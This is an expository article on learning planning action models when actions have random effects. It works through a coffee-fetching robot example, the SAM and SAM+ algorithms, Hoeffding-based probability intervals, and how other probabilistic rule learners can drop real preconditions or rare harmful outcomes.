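# Learning safe action models when actions have random effects

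## Random effects, recorded executions and the meaning of a safe model

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions that lead from a given situation to a goal. A planning program, or planner, works from an action model, which is a formal description of when each action is possible and what it changes. People usually write these models by hand, which is slow and error-prone. Random effects make the job harder because people must also supply probabilities. The alternative is to learn the model from records of what happened when a person or another program acted in the same domain. Someone who plans with a learned model needs to know how far to trust the plans.

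### A robot that fetches coffee

*An Example of the SAM+ Algorithm for Learning Action Models* (Juba and Stern, 2022) uses a robot that fetches coffee for an office worker on a rainy day. Five facts describe any situation in this Simplified Coffee domain: whether the robot is in the office, whether it has an umbrella, whether it is wet, whether it has coffee, and whether the user has coffee. Each of these facts is a fluent, which means it is either true or false at any moment. A literal is a fluent or its negation, so "wet" and "not wet" are two literals of one fluent, and the domain has ten literals. A state gives every fluent a value, so five fluents allow 32 states.

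The robot has seven actions. It can buy coffee, pick up the umbrella, deliver the coffee, leave the office with or without the umbrella, and come back with or without it. Each action has preconditions, which are literals that must hold before the robot can take it, and effects, which are literals that the action makes true. Buying coffee has one precondition (the robot is outside the office) and one effect (the robot has coffee). An action leaves everything outside its effects unchanged.

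Rain brings in the randomness. Leaving the office without an umbrella wets the robot with probability 0.9, and so does coming back without one. Here is one way to write the action of leaving in the Probabilistic Planning Domain Definition Language (PPDDL):

```
(:action leave-without-umbrella
  :precondition (and (not (has-umbrella))
                     (in-office))
  :effect (and (probabilistic 0.9 (is-wet))
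               (not (in-office))))
```

Younes and Littman described this language in *PPDDL1.0* for the 2004 International Planning Competition. It extends PDDL, the standard language for planning without randomness. The stated probability is 0.9, and PPDDL assigns the remaining 0.1 to an outcome in which nothing further changes. So the robot always ends up outside, and one time in ten it is still dry.

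When effects are fixed, a plan is a sequence of actions. Younes, Littman and colleagues (2005) point out in *The First Probabilistic Track of the International Planning Competition* that a sequence may not be enough when effects are random, because the best next action can depend on how the earlier ones turned out. In their own, fuller coffee domain, handing over the coffee works with probability 0.8, and when it fails, the robot loses the coffee half the time. The robot should try again if it still has the coffee, but must go back to the shop if it has lost it. The solution is therefore a policy, a rule that chooses an action in each state that may arise. Unless the problem states another objective, the planner looks for the policy with the highest probability of reaching the goal.

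In the simplified domain, the goal is that the user has coffee and the robot is not wet. No action dries the robot, so it fails if it gets wet even once. If it picks up the umbrella first, it is certain to reach the goal in five actions. Without the umbrella it needs only four, but the probability that it stays dry there and back is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent.

### Learning from records alone

Suppose the robot's designers know which fluents and actions exist, but not the preconditions, effects or probabilities. They also have a set of traces. A trace is a recorded execution, an alternating sequence of states and actions. A learning algorithm can split it into action triples, each consisting of the state before, the action and the state after. Juba and Stern's worked example has four traces, and in each one the robot starts in the office, dry and without an umbrella or coffee.

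| Trace | Actions | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Leave without umbrella | The robot gets wet on the way out |
| T2 | Leave without umbrella, buy coffee, return without umbrella | Dry on the way out, wet on the way back |
| T3 | Leave without umbrella, buy coffee, return without umbrella, deliver | Dry throughout; the user gets coffee |
| T4 | Pick up umbrella, leave with it, buy coffee, return with it, deliver | Dry throughout; the user gets coffee |

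Juba and Stern (2022) define the learning problem formally in *Learning Probably Approximately Complete and Safe Action Models for Stochastic Worlds*. The traces are fully observed and free of noise, so every recorded state has the correct value of every fluent. A trace need not reach its goal, and T1 and T2 do not. But every action in a trace is one that the robot could take, so the data contain no attempts that failed because a precondition was not met.

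The algorithm also cannot collect such examples itself. Some other learners can, such as the online learner in *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026), which acts in the environment and observes after each attempt whether the action succeeded. In *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, Stern and Juba (2017) consider settings where the consequences of a failed attempt are too serious, or where the agent cannot make a new plan after one. Their example is a team of nano-robots delivering a drug inside a human body, where the planner has to avoid experimenting to find out what an action does.

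The theory assumes that planning problems, each with a start state and a goal, are drawn from a fixed probability distribution, and that a person or program produces a policy for every problem drawn. Each trace records one execution of one policy. Nobody needs to know the distribution, and Stern and Juba stress that it can be arbitrary, so the traces might come from a human expert or from a sophisticated planner whose workings are secret. Their algorithm does not use the goals behind the traces.

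The learner must return a model that serves new goals, whereas in most reinforcement learning a system learns a policy for a single fixed reward. A robot with an action model can fetch coffee today and wait outside under its umbrella tomorrow without retraining. The assumption about the distribution limits what can be guaranteed for new problems. If they come from the same distribution as the old ones, actions and situations that are rare in the traces will rarely be needed. Problems from a different distribution may require something the traces lack.

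### Three rules for fixed effects

It helps to switch the randomness off for a moment and suppose that each action has the same effects every time. For this case Stern and Juba gave an algorithm in 2017. Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, restated it as three inference rules, extended it to actions with parameters, and named the result Safe Action Model (SAM) learning. For every action triple:

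- **Not a precondition.** A literal absent before the action is not a precondition of it.
- **Not an effect.** A literal absent after the action is not an effect of it.
- **Must be an effect.** A literal absent before the action and present after it is an effect.

In symbols, for a triple (s, a, s′) and a literal ℓ: if ℓ ∉ s then ℓ ∉ pre(a); if ℓ ∉ s′ then ℓ ∉ eff(a); if ℓ ∈ s′ \ s then ℓ ∈ eff(a). These rules follow from the definitions of preconditions and effects and the assumption that only the agent's actions change the state. They also depend heavily on accurate data, because a single reading that wrongly shows a literal as absent before an action would rule out a real precondition.

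SAM starts from the most cautious model possible, in which every action has no effects and has all literals as preconditions, including contradictory pairs. It then applies the rules to each triple, deleting preconditions and adding effects. An action's learned preconditions are the literals that held every time it was taken, and its learned effects are those that became true at least once when it was taken.

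Buying coffee has fixed effects even in the rainy version, and it occurs in T2, T3 and T4. The robot has an umbrella in T4 but not in T2 or T3, so SAM rules out both umbrella literals as preconditions. In all three traces, the robot is outside, dry and without coffee, and the user has no coffee. SAM keeps those four literals as preconditions, but only "outside" is a real one. It learns the effect correctly. Under the resulting model, a wet robot cannot buy coffee, although it can in the real domain.

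This extra caution makes the plans reliable. If a literal held before every recorded use of an action, SAM keeps it as a precondition. Otherwise, the literal was absent before the action in at least one triple, and that triple is enough to determine whether the literal is an effect. It is an effect if it appeared after the action, and not if it stayed absent. The only literals that can remain undetermined as effects are therefore those that the learned model already requires as preconditions.

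Such an open question does no harm. Suppose the coffee shop has a hand dryer, so that buying coffee also makes the robot dry. The four traces cannot reveal this, since the robot was dry at every purchase. But in the learned model, the robot can buy coffee only when it is dry, and drying a dry robot changes nothing. So whenever the learned model allows an action, the real domain allows it too, and both give the same next state. This is the definition of a safe model for fixed effects. Because it holds at each step, the whole plan ends in exactly the state that the planner predicted, with the goal reached.

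This guarantee holds for every start state and every goal, and for any number of traces. With no traces, SAM returns a model with no usable actions, so the model cannot produce a bad plan. But the model may rule out plans that would work. In an example by Stern and Juba with one truck and one package, the model learned from a single trace allows the truck to drive from A to B only while the package is at a particular place, and a second trace removes this unnecessary condition. Juba and colleagues prove that, for actions without parameters, no safe model consistent with the same traces permits more than SAM's does. Aineto and Scala (2024), in *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*, place such a model at the pessimistic end of the range of models that fit the data. Models at the optimistic end never miss a plan that exists, but their plans often fail in practice.

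Juba and colleagues also bound how often the cautious model comes up short. For a domain without parameters, with |F| fluents and |A| actions, their bound reduces to

m ≥ (1/ε) · (2 ln 3 · |F| · |A| + ln(1/δ))

traces. With that many, the probability is at least 1 − δ that the learned model can solve all but a fraction ε of the solvable problems in the distribution. A deterministic domain the size of the coffee example would need about 1,600 traces with ε and δ both at 5 percent. For a small logistics domain with parameters, where one observation of a truck informs the model about all trucks, the figure is 324. Practice was far kinder: on twelve domains from the planning competition, SAM recovered the real model from at most two traces. The bound has to cover every possible distribution of problems, including very awkward ones.

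The failure probability δ in this result applies only to completeness. An unlucky set of traces leaves the planner with too few plans but never leads it to produce a plan that fails.

### What a dry exit proves

When rain is random, no model with fixed effects fits both T1 and T2. In T2 the robot leaves without an umbrella and stays dry, so by the "not an effect" rule, wetness is not an effect of leaving. In T1 it leaves from the same state and gets wet, so by the "must be an effect" rule, wetness is an effect of leaving.

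Traces that contain no contradiction are more dangerous than traces that do, because a contradiction can at least be detected. If T3 were the only trace, SAM would learn that leaving, buying, returning and delivering change only where the robot and the coffee are. Given the same problem again, the planner would return the four-step plan without an umbrella. Under the learned model, that plan would be certain to succeed, but its real chance of success is 1 percent.

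More data make this kind of error less likely but never rule it out. If an action has some effect with probability p, then n independent executions all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. In the rain example, the chance of three dry exits in a row is one in a thousand. For an effect with probability 0.01, a hundred executions in a row miss it about 37 percent of the time. If leaving one office never wets the robot and leaving another wets it once in a thousand exits, both offices can easily produce the same hundred dry exits. An algorithm that sees only the traces must return the same model for both, and if that model excludes wetness, it is wrong about the second office. Similarly, a hundred exits that all put the robot outside do not prove that leaving always works.

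Keeping every unsettled literal as a precondition, which worked for the hand dryer, does not preserve strict safety when effects are random, because no literal is ever settled. In the traces, the robot never acquires an umbrella by leaving without one, but no finite number of traces can rule this out. To make that possibility harmless, the model would have to require that the robot already has an umbrella, while the action's real precondition is that it has none, so the action could never be used. Every other action would also become unusable, since half of all literals are absent from any state and each would have to be a precondition. Only a model that permits no actions would then be strictly safe, so Juba and Stern conclude that strict safety is unattainable with random effects.

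Random effects weaken only the rules for learning effects. The "not a precondition" rule still holds because every recorded action was possible when it was taken, so every action the learned model allows is guaranteed to be possible in the real domain. The "must be an effect" rule holds in a weaker form. A literal that newly appears is an effect with some positive probability, but after one appearance that probability could still have almost any value. The "not an effect" rule no longer holds, and we can conclude only that a literal that has stayed absent through many executions is probably an unlikely effect. SAM+, Juba and Stern's extension of SAM to random effects, expresses this uncertainty by giving each effect an interval of probabilities.

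### Safety and completeness with a margin

When actions have random effects, a model is safe if every action it allows is actually applicable and every interval it gives contains the true probability. An unrepresentative set of traces can always produce an interval that misses the true probability, so the learner can guarantee safety only with high probability. The user chooses a failure probability δ in advance, and the chance, over the draw of the traces, that any part of the learned model is wrong is at most δ. With δ at 0.05, for example, the traces have at most a 5% chance of producing a faulty model. When effects are fixed, the safety guarantee does not need to allow for this chance of failure.

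Safety in this sense is easy to achieve on its own. Juba and Stern note that a model that assigns every effect the interval from 0 to 1 is safe for any domain, but useless. So the learner must also guarantee approximate completeness. If the policies behind the traces reach their goals with probability p, the learned model must contain policies that reach their goals with probability at least p − ε, where the user again chooses the error allowance ε. The probability p accounts for both the random draw of a problem and the random outcomes of execution. If the policies never solve half the problems and solve the other half 60 percent of the time, p is 0.3.

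The learned model is judged against the recorded behaviour, which may be far from the best possible. If all the traces had come from robots that never touched the umbrella, the learned model would have no usable action for picking one up. The learner would then only have to come within 5 percentage points of a 1 percent success rate, and a success rate of zero would be enough.

Later work offers the same two guarantees. In *Stochastic Safe Action Model Learning*, Deng and Juba (2023) describe safety as permitting actions only in states where the learned model of the dynamics is guaranteed to be accurate. Their algorithm has the same name as the paper. The version that Deng and Juba (2026) presented at the Conference on Learning Theory drops the 2022 work's assumption that an action affects each fluent independently of the others.

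In all of these definitions, "safe" describes the model, and a safe model can allow bad policies. A model with the correct 0.9 chance of a soaking is safe, but walking without an umbrella still fails 99 times in 100. Unlike the model learned from T3 alone, this model lets a planner calculate those odds beforehand and send the robot for the umbrella.

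## Learners of probabilistic rules that promise no safety

Before SAM+, researchers who learned models with random effects mostly looked for the model that best explained the data. They judged it by its predictions or by how well a planner performed with it. In *Learning Symbolic Models of Stochastic Domains* (2007), Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling learned such a model for a simulated robot gripper that stacks blocks on a table. Their simulator follows the physics of solid bodies, so piles can fall over, and the gripper is unreliable even with blocks of the right size. Their earlier algorithm, from *Learning Probabilistic Relational Planning Rules* (2004), worked on traditional planning domains, but they judged it not robust enough for the simulator.

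The robot can pick up a block or put down the one it holds, and it can attempt either action in any state. If it reaches for a block in the middle of a stack, for instance, it usually lifts the one on top. So this model has no preconditions that forbid an action, and it has to predict what will happen in every kind of situation.

### Noisy deictic rules

Pasula and colleagues call their rules noisy deictic rules. Here is one, in words, that their algorithm learned for putting the held block on a block X that is somewhere in a stack.

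```
put-on(X)
  references:  Y = the block at the top of X's stack
               Z = the block in the gripper
               T = the table
  context:     Y is small
  outcomes:    0.62   Z is on Y
               0.12   Z is on T
               0.04   Z and Y are on T, and Y is no longer on X
               0.22   noise
```

An action can have several rules, and the context determines which one applies. Each outcome is a set of changes that happen together, and everything else stays the same. In the third outcome, both blocks fall at once, which a model that treats every effect as independent could not express.

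"Deictic" refers to how the rule picks out objects. The action names only X, and the rule describes the other objects by their relation to X. If a description fits no object, or more than one, the rule does not apply. In a standard planning language, an action has to list every object it may change, so picking up a block needs two arguments, the block and whatever it rests on. Because the deictic rule names no particular block, it works on tables with different blocks too. The algorithm can also build new concepts for contexts and references, deriving "top of the stack" and "height" from little more than the relation "on".

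The noise outcome covers results that Pasula and colleagues did not want to list individually or treat as impossible, such as the vast number of ways blocks can land when a tall stack topples. It has a probability but no description of the result. A default rule with two outcomes, "no change" and "noise", applies to situations that no other rule covers.

The learner still needs a number for how probable a particular next state is under noise, and it uses a small constant, p_min, which Pasula and colleagues set at 0.0000001. For a rule r, the estimated probability of moving from state s to state s′ is

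P̂(s′ | s, a, r) = p_min · P(noise) + Σ P(outcome i),

where the sum covers the outcomes that lead from s to s′. Pasula and colleagues describe this as a lower bound on the transition probability. It allows for what the rule leaves undescribed, but not for how little data the rule may rest on. A probability of 0.62 looks the same whether it comes from ten examples or ten thousand.

### A score and three nested searches

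The learner starts from action triples and looks for the set of rules R with the highest score:

S(R) = Σ log P̂(s′ | s, a, r) − α · (number of literals in R)

The first term is the log-likelihood, summed over all examples, where r is the rule that covers each example. It is higher when the rules make the recorded data more probable. The second term penalises complexity. With α at 0.5, each literal lowers the score by 0.5.

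Finding the best rule set is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. Pasula and colleagues use a greedy search with two further searches nested inside it:

- **Rule sets.** The outer search begins with only the default rule, so that every change counts as noise. Eleven operators propose new rule sets, for example by adding a rule for an unexplained example, dropping a literal from a context or adding a reference. The search takes the best proposal and stops when none improves the score.
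- **Outcomes.** For each proposed rule, the middle search fills in the outcomes. It first writes down every set of changes seen in the data, then merges and removes outcomes while the score improves.
- **Probabilities.** For each set of outcomes, the inner search finds the probabilities that maximise the likelihood. If every example fits exactly one outcome, these are simply the observed frequencies.

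Pasula and colleagues illustrate the middle search with an action that turns two coins either both to heads or both to tails, with equal probability. In four examples, the changes are "first coin to heads", "second coin to heads", "both to tails" and "none". The search merges these into the two real outcomes, since "both heads" also describes the example in which both coins already showed heads. But three of the four examples end in heads, so the inner search would give heads a probability of 0.75 instead of 0.5. The rule would list the correct outcomes but include no indication that their probabilities are unreliable.

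In a second example, the outer search runs on three attempts to put a block on block B1. In two of them, B1 has another block on top of it, and the held block lands on that block once and on the table once. In the third, B1 is clear and the held block lands on it.

| Rule set | Score |
|---|---|
| Default rule only, with all three attempts as noise | −21 |
| One rule: the block lands on B1, on the table, or noise | −10.4 |
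| The same rule with a reference to the block on top of B1 | −10.1 |
| A second rule for the case where B1 is clear | −4.6 |

The score rises at every step, so the search must end, usually at a local optimum, where no single operator can raise the score but a better rule set may exist. Termination is the only guarantee Pasula and colleagues give for the search, and it does not limit how far the learned probabilities may be from the real ones.

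### How well the rules predict and plan

Pasula and colleagues first tested the algorithm in two symbolic domains whose true rules they knew. In the "slippery gripper" domain, a dry gripper lifts one block off another with probability 0.7 and a wet gripper with probability 0.33. Painting a block wets the gripper with probability 0.1. In the "trucks and drivers" domain, a driver who sets out on foot ends up at a random connected location with probability 0.1. They trained on 100 to 1,000 examples and repeated each experiment ten times.

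They measured error as the average variational distance over 400 fresh test examples:

VD = (1/|E|) · Σ |P(e) − P̂(e)|

The error is the average gap between the true and learned probabilities of what happened. Rules that refer to objects only through relations had the smallest error for three of the four actions tested. The exception was walking, because these rules cannot specify a random destination. Versions that could use the names of particular places eventually had a smaller error for walking.

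The physics simulator had no known true rules to compare with, so the model was judged by the planner's results. The reward was the average height of the blocks, summed over a run. A robot that did nothing scored 9.2, and a person directing the gripper averaged 16.2. With up to 1,000 training examples, the full algorithm came close to the person's score. Without the noise outcome, the algorithm had to account for every change in the examples, so it overfitted, and the reward fell to about the level of doing nothing. The model therefore needed the noise outcome to be useful, even though that outcome hides part of what can happen from the planner.

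Their examples differ from the traces that SAM+ uses. They put the simulator into random states and chose actions at random, but arranged the states so that the action had a chance of changing something in about half the examples. The data therefore include many actions that changed nothing.

### Noisy sensors, missing facts and surgical notes

Pasula and colleagues assume that the robot observes every state completely and correctly, an assumption they call "ultimately indefensible". *Learning STRIPS Operators from Noisy and Incomplete Observations* (Mourão, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2012) drops this assumption, but only for actions with fixed effects. (STRIPS is the classic form of planning rule, with preconditions and effects.) In the experiments, the learner saw as little as 10 percent of the fluents after each action, and up to 5 percent of the readings were wrong.

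The first stage of their method trains a classifier for each pair of an action and a fluent to predict whether the action will change the fluent. These classifiers tolerate errors and gaps, but a planner cannot use them as rules. The second stage extracts a rule by taking a state for which the classifier predicts a change and repeatedly deleting the literal that contributes least to the prediction. It stops when another deletion would make the rule cover a case in which nothing changed. It then merges the results into a single rule for each action and filters out literals that look like noise.

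Mourão and colleagues tested this on five domains from the planning competition. After about 5,000 examples, fewer than 10 percent of the possible literals in preconditions and effects were wrong, at every level of noise and observability they tried. SAM could not have used these data, because a single false reading can mislead it. At 1 percent noise, the chance that a real precondition is read correctly in all of 100 recorded uses of its action is only 37 percent.

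Rodrigues, Gérard and Rouveirol (2011) and Ng and Petrick (2019) revise their rules as new examples come in. Juba and Stern group both with Pasula and colleagues and Mourão and colleagues, and report that none of this work gives theoretical guarantees. They also describe the whole group as learning PPDDL from incomplete observations, which is too broad because Pasula and colleagues need complete observations and Mourão and colleagues learn rules without probabilities.

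Martínez and colleagues (2017) also model changes that the agent did not cause. SAM+ does not model these, so if someone handed the user a coffee while the robot walked back to the office, SAM+ would record the user having coffee as a possible effect of walking. Juba and Stern note that Martínez and colleagues give no bounds on running time or on the number of examples, and do not relate the score they optimise to the quality of the model.

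Language models have made it possible to learn from ordinary text. *A Neurosymbolic Approach for Constructing Planning Domain Models from Clinical Narratives* (Singh, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) presents NSPIN, which builds a PPDDL model from 2,660 surgical notes. Nine surgeons wrote the notes after keyhole operations to remove children's appendixes. A language model reads each note five times and lists the actions and observations, and NSPIN keeps what most of the readings agree on. The language model then fills in, again by majority, steps that the surgeon left out as obvious, such as securing the base of the appendix before cutting it.

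NSPIN estimates each effect's probability from its frequency in these reconstructed sequences. It learns preconditions from what usually came before an action, and a second language model proposes revisions to them. For each of the nine surgeons in turn, Singh and colleagues tested a model learned without that surgeon's notes. The model's top prediction of what the surgeon would observe after an action was right 88 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for a model that a language model wrote from a description alone. For the surgeon's next action, the figures were 42 and 20 percent. SAM+ could not have learned from these notes because it requires complete states, which clinical notes don't record. Singh and colleagues suggest using such models in training simulators and in reviews of surgical notes, and they state no safety guarantee.

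### How a real precondition disappears

SAM keeps every literal that was true each time the robot took an action, whereas a learner that penalises complexity tends to delete those literals. Pasula and colleagues say their algorithm removes from a new rule any literal that is always true in the training examples, because it lowers the score by half a point without improving the likelihood.

The coffee robot's three purchases, all made outside the office, show the effect. A rule with the context "outside" and the certain outcome "the robot has coffee" fits all three purchases perfectly and contains two literals, so its score is −1. Without the context, the rule fits them equally well and scores −0.5. The search therefore selects the rule without the context, which allows the robot to buy coffee anywhere. A planner using that rule would have the robot buy coffee in the office and deliver it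 there, although it is impossible to buy coffee in the office.

A single failed attempt would correct this. Suppose the robot had also tried to buy coffee in the office and nothing had happened. The rule without a context would need two outcomes, with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, and its score would fall to about −1.48. The rule with the context would still score −1, because the default rule accounts for the failure without lowering the score. The data in Pasula and colleagues' experiments contain many failed attempts, so the trimming does little harm there. Using such a score is dangerous on traces like the coffee robot's, which contain no failed attempts.

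NSPIN lost a real precondition in practice. It was set to keep a precondition if it held in 80 percent of the sequences, because a stricter setting of 100 percent did less well on the training data. A clinical expert reviewed three actions and found that one, securing the base of the appendix, lacked a necessary condition. The surgeon must first free the appendix from the surrounding tissue, but the learned model treated this step as helpful rather than required.

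The tests on unseen notes could not have revealed the gap, because the notes record only actions that surgeons carried out and so include none that the action model should have ruled out. Singh and colleagues measured how often the learned preconditions ruled out an action that the surgeon took. The language model's revisions cut this rate from 36 to 16 percent, which makes the action model more useful, but a model with no preconditions would get a perfect score of zero.

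### The outcome that never appeared

A harmful outcome with probability 0.02 has about a 0.36 chance (0.98^50) of never occurring in 50 executions of an action. If it never occurs, maximum likelihood sets its probability to zero. The noise outcome gives no protection, because if the other outcomes explain every example, the likelihood is highest when noise also has probability zero. SAM+ would instead give the unseen effect a probability range from zero to an upper bound that shrinks as executions accumulate.

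The other possibilities are less worrying. The harm appears exactly once with probability 0.37, which makes the estimate correct, and more than once with probability 0.26, which makes the estimate at least twice the true value. Over many sets of data, the estimates average to the true value.

However, a planner picks the action with the best predicted outcome rather than averaging over actions, so it favours actions whose harm happened not to show up in the data. Suppose the robot has five ways of doing a job, each with the same 2 percent risk and 50 recorded executions. The chance that at least one of them has no recorded harm is 1 − (1 − 0.36)^5, or about 90 percent. If so, the planner will choose such an action and predict no risk.

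This mistake barely affects average measures of accuracy. If an action has a harmless outcome with probability 0.98 and a harmful one with probability 0.02, and the model gives them 1 and 0, the variational distance is 0.02. The charts of this distance in Pasula and colleagues' paper run up to 0.35. A model that gave the harmful outcome a probability of 0.04 would have the same distance of 0.02 but err on the side of caution. The error rate that Mourão and colleagues use also fails to separate unsafe mistakes from cautious ones, because it counts a missing precondition the same as an unnecessary one.

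Some learners also discard harms they have seen. NSPIN deletes any effect with an estimated probability below 0.01. If surgeons took some action once in each of the 2,660 notes and a complication followed 13 times, the model would leave out the complication. Mourão and colleagues' filter rejects effects that are much rarer than the action's other effects, since these are probably sensor errors. That makes sense when effects are fixed, but when they are random, it can be hard to tell a rare effect from a sensor error. If 5 percent of readings are wrong, a robot that never gets wet will seem wet after 5 percent of its trips, and one that really gets wet 2 percent of the time will seem wet after 6.8 percent. Over 50 trips, the difference is about one reading.

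Pasula and colleagues' score favors describing even an outcome seen only once, provided that the description is short and the rule can refer to the objects involved. With their value of p_min, treating an example as noise lowers the score by seven points, as much as adding 14 literals does. Describing a large accident can take more literals than that. If eight blocks fall to the table, the description needs one literal for the place each block left and another for where it landed. These 16 literals lower the score by eight points, so the score is higher if the collapse is treated as noise.

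The planner then has to assign a value to noise without knowing which outcomes it includes. Pasula and colleagues set this value at 75 percent of the value of staying in the current state, so a collapse counts as a mild setback. In the rule for putting down a block, noise has a probability of 0.22. If every noise outcome were worth nothing, the planner would overrate the action by 0.22 × 0.75, or about 16 percent of the value of staying put. Pasula and colleagues say that the 75 percent is a guess, and that a fallen tower matters more when the goal is a tall stack than when it is to put every block on the table. They hoped to learn separate values for noise outcomes, so that a planner could tell which ones to avoid.

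## How SAM+ learns preconditions and probability intervals

SAM+ gives each possible effect a range of probabilities instead of using a noise outcome whose value a planner must guess. Juba and Stern call this format PPDDL with imprecise probabilities. They adapted it from Markov decision processes with imprecise probabilities, which Satia and Lave introduced in 1973. An interval model represents a family of ordinary PPDDL models, one for each way of picking a probability from every interval. A cautious planner rates a policy by its chance of reaching the goal in the least favourable model in that family.

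The algorithm takes the traces and a value for δ as input. In the formulas below, δ applies to one interval at a time, so with a δ of 0.1, each interval has up to a 10 percent chance of missing the true probability. A guarantee that covers the whole model at once requires a smaller δ for each interval.

### Preconditions are whatever was always true

SAM+ learns preconditions exactly as SAM does, by keeping the literals shared by all the states in which the robot took the action:

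pre(a) = ⋂ s, over all triples (s, a, s′) for action a.

As with fixed effects, this list is certain to contain every real precondition, however few or unrepresentative the traces are. The guarantee therefore does not depend on δ.

The cost is a list that is too long. These are the preconditions that follow from the four traces of the coffee robot:

| Action | Recorded uses | Real preconditions | Extra learned preconditions |
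|---|---|---|---|
| Leave without umbrella | 3 | In office, no umbrella | Dry, robot has no coffee, user has no coffee |
| Return without umbrella | 2 | Outside, no umbrella | Dry, robot has coffee, user has no coffee |
| Buy coffee | 3 | Outside | Dry, robot has no coffee, user has no coffee |
| Pick up umbrella | 1 | In office, no umbrella | Dry, robot has no coffee, user has no coffee |
| Leave with umbrella | 1 | In office, has umbrella | Dry, robot has no coffee, user has no coffee |
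| Return with umbrella | 1 | Outside, has umbrella | Dry, robot has coffee, user has no coffee |
| Deliver coffee | 2 | In office, robot has coffee, user has no coffee | Dry |

All seven actions require a dry robot, because T1 and T2 both end as soon as the robot gets wet. A wet robot can therefore do nothing under this model. This doesn't matter if the goal includes staying dry, since a wet robot has already failed. But if the user wants coffee and does not mind a wet robot, the four-step trip without an umbrella works every time in the real domain, while in the learned model the robot gets stuck as soon as it gets wet. The robot also can't run a second errand after a delivery, because every action requires that the user has no coffee.

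Adding a hundred more copies of the same four traces would not change this table. SAM+ removes a condition from the list only when a trace shows the action being used in a state where that condition is false, and one such use is enough. If the robot were already wet 5 percent of the time when it left the office, the extra condition "dry" would have about an 8 percent chance (0.95^50) of remaining on the list after 50 recorded exits.

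SAM+'s certainty about preconditions depends on two assumptions. The first is that the recorded states contain no errors. Juba and colleagues consider this reasonable in video games and other digital environments, and in places with reliable sensors, such as warehouses built for robots. The second is that an action's preconditions are a list of literals that must all hold. Suppose a door opens to anyone with a key or a badge, and the traces include one person with only a key and another with only a badge. Neither literal holds in both cases, so the learned model would allow someone with neither to open the door.

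### Which executions count as evidence

To learn effects, SAM+ uses only triples in which the literal was absent before the action. If the robot was already wet when it left the office, it is wet afterwards whether or not it was rained on, so this case doesn't help estimate the chance that leaving makes it wet.

Counting such exits would make the estimate too low or too high. Suppose 100 dry robots leave without an umbrella and 90 get wet, and another 100 robots leave already wet. The right estimate is 90/100, or 0.9. If the learner treated all 200 exits as trials, it would get 0.45 by counting only the 90 robots that became wet, or 0.95 by counting all 190 that ended up wet.

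So for each action and literal, SAM+ keeps two counts:

- N is the number of uses of the action in which the literal was absent beforehand.
- k is the number of those uses after which the literal was present.

Every state contains exactly one of the two literals of each fluent, so an exit by a dry robot is a trial for "wet", and an exit by a wet robot is a trial for "dry". When N is zero, the traces contain no evidence, so SAM+ returns the interval from 0 to 1. N is zero only for literals that held every time the action was used, and these are exactly the learned preconditions. The wide interval is harmless for the same reason as in the hand-dryer example.

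SAM+ combines counts for an action across the different states in which it was used. This is valid if, as Juba and Stern assume, the chance of gaining a literal depends only on the action and on the literal being absent, and literals change independently of each other. A general model of the coffee domain, with a separate distribution over next states for each state and action, would need 7 × 32 × 31 = 6,944 numbers. SAM+ needs only 70 intervals, one for each combination of ten literals and seven actions, but the independence assumption is false for many actions.

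### Effects that sometimes occur

Suppose that the literal appeared in some of the N trials but not in all of them. The natural estimate of its probability p is the observed frequency k/N. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how often the frequency of N independent trials strays from p by γ or more:

P(|k/N − p| ≥ γ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2γ²N).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for γ gives the interval

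k/N ± √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) ).

SAM+ cuts off anything below 0 or above 1. A smaller δ widens the interval, as one would expect from a demand for more confidence. (A sentence in the 2022 paper has this the wrong way round, but the formulas are right.)

The number of trials in a trace can depend on their outcomes, as when a robot repeats an action until it works. Juba and Stern therefore use the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which allows later trials to depend on earlier results. They score each trial 1 or 0, subtract the true probability, and keep a running total. Whatever has happened so far, the next trial changes this total by zero on average, so the inequality applies.

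Their proof then applies the inequality with N as the number of trials the policy produced, but the inequality only covers a number fixed in advance. A policy that repeated an action until an effect's observed frequency looked unusual, and then stopped, could make the interval miss the true probability with probability much higher than δ. One standard fix is to divide δ among all the values N might take. With at most 1,000 trials and δ at 0.1, that makes the interval about 1.8 times as wide. The problem does not arise in the coffee traces, where no trace uses an action twice and the result of an action can't affect how often the robot tries it.

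### Effects that never or always occurred

Now suppose that the literal never appeared in N trials. If its true probability is at least ε, the chance of such a record is at most

(1 − ε)^N ≤ exp(−εN).

This equals δ when ε is ln(1/δ)/N. Any larger probability would have produced a blank record less than a fraction δ of the time, so SAM+ returns

[0, ln(1/δ)/N].

When δ is 0.05, the upper end is almost exactly 3/N. Medical statisticians use the same bound for side effects that no patient in a trial has had. If none of 1,500 patients has a given side effect, its rate is probably below 1 in 500.

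If the literal appeared in all N trials, the same argument applies to the chance that it fails to appear, and the interval is

[1 − ln(1/δ)/N, 1].

Both intervals remain valid even if a policy chooses when to stop. A run of N trials without the effect contains every shorter run, so such a record would already have been too unlikely when N first reached ln(1/δ)/p.

The harmful outcome has probability 0.02 but never appeared in 50 executions. With δ = 0.1, SAM+ gives its probability a range from 0 to 0.046 instead of an estimate of zero. A planner that prepares for the worst case then assumes the outcome is more than twice as likely as it is.

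With more data, the intervals shrink much faster when every observation had the same result than when the results were mixed. The figures below are for δ = 0.1.

| Trials N | Mixed record: margin on each side of k/N | Unbroken record: width of interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| 30 | 0.22 | 0.077 |
| 300 | 0.07 | 0.0077 |
| 3,000 | 0.022 | 0.00077 |

The exponents in the two derivations explain the difference. For a mixed record the exponent contains γ²N, so halving the margin takes four times as many trials, while for an unbroken record it contains εN, so halving the margin takes only twice as many. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, for example, the number of heads typically differs from 50 by about five, and in 10,000 tosses it differs from 5,000 by about 50, so a hundred times the data makes the frequency only ten times as accurate. The estimate is more accurate for an event that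 has never happened. If its probability were 5/N, the chance of not seeing it in N trials would be less than 1 percent, so its probability can't plausibly be much larger than 1/N.

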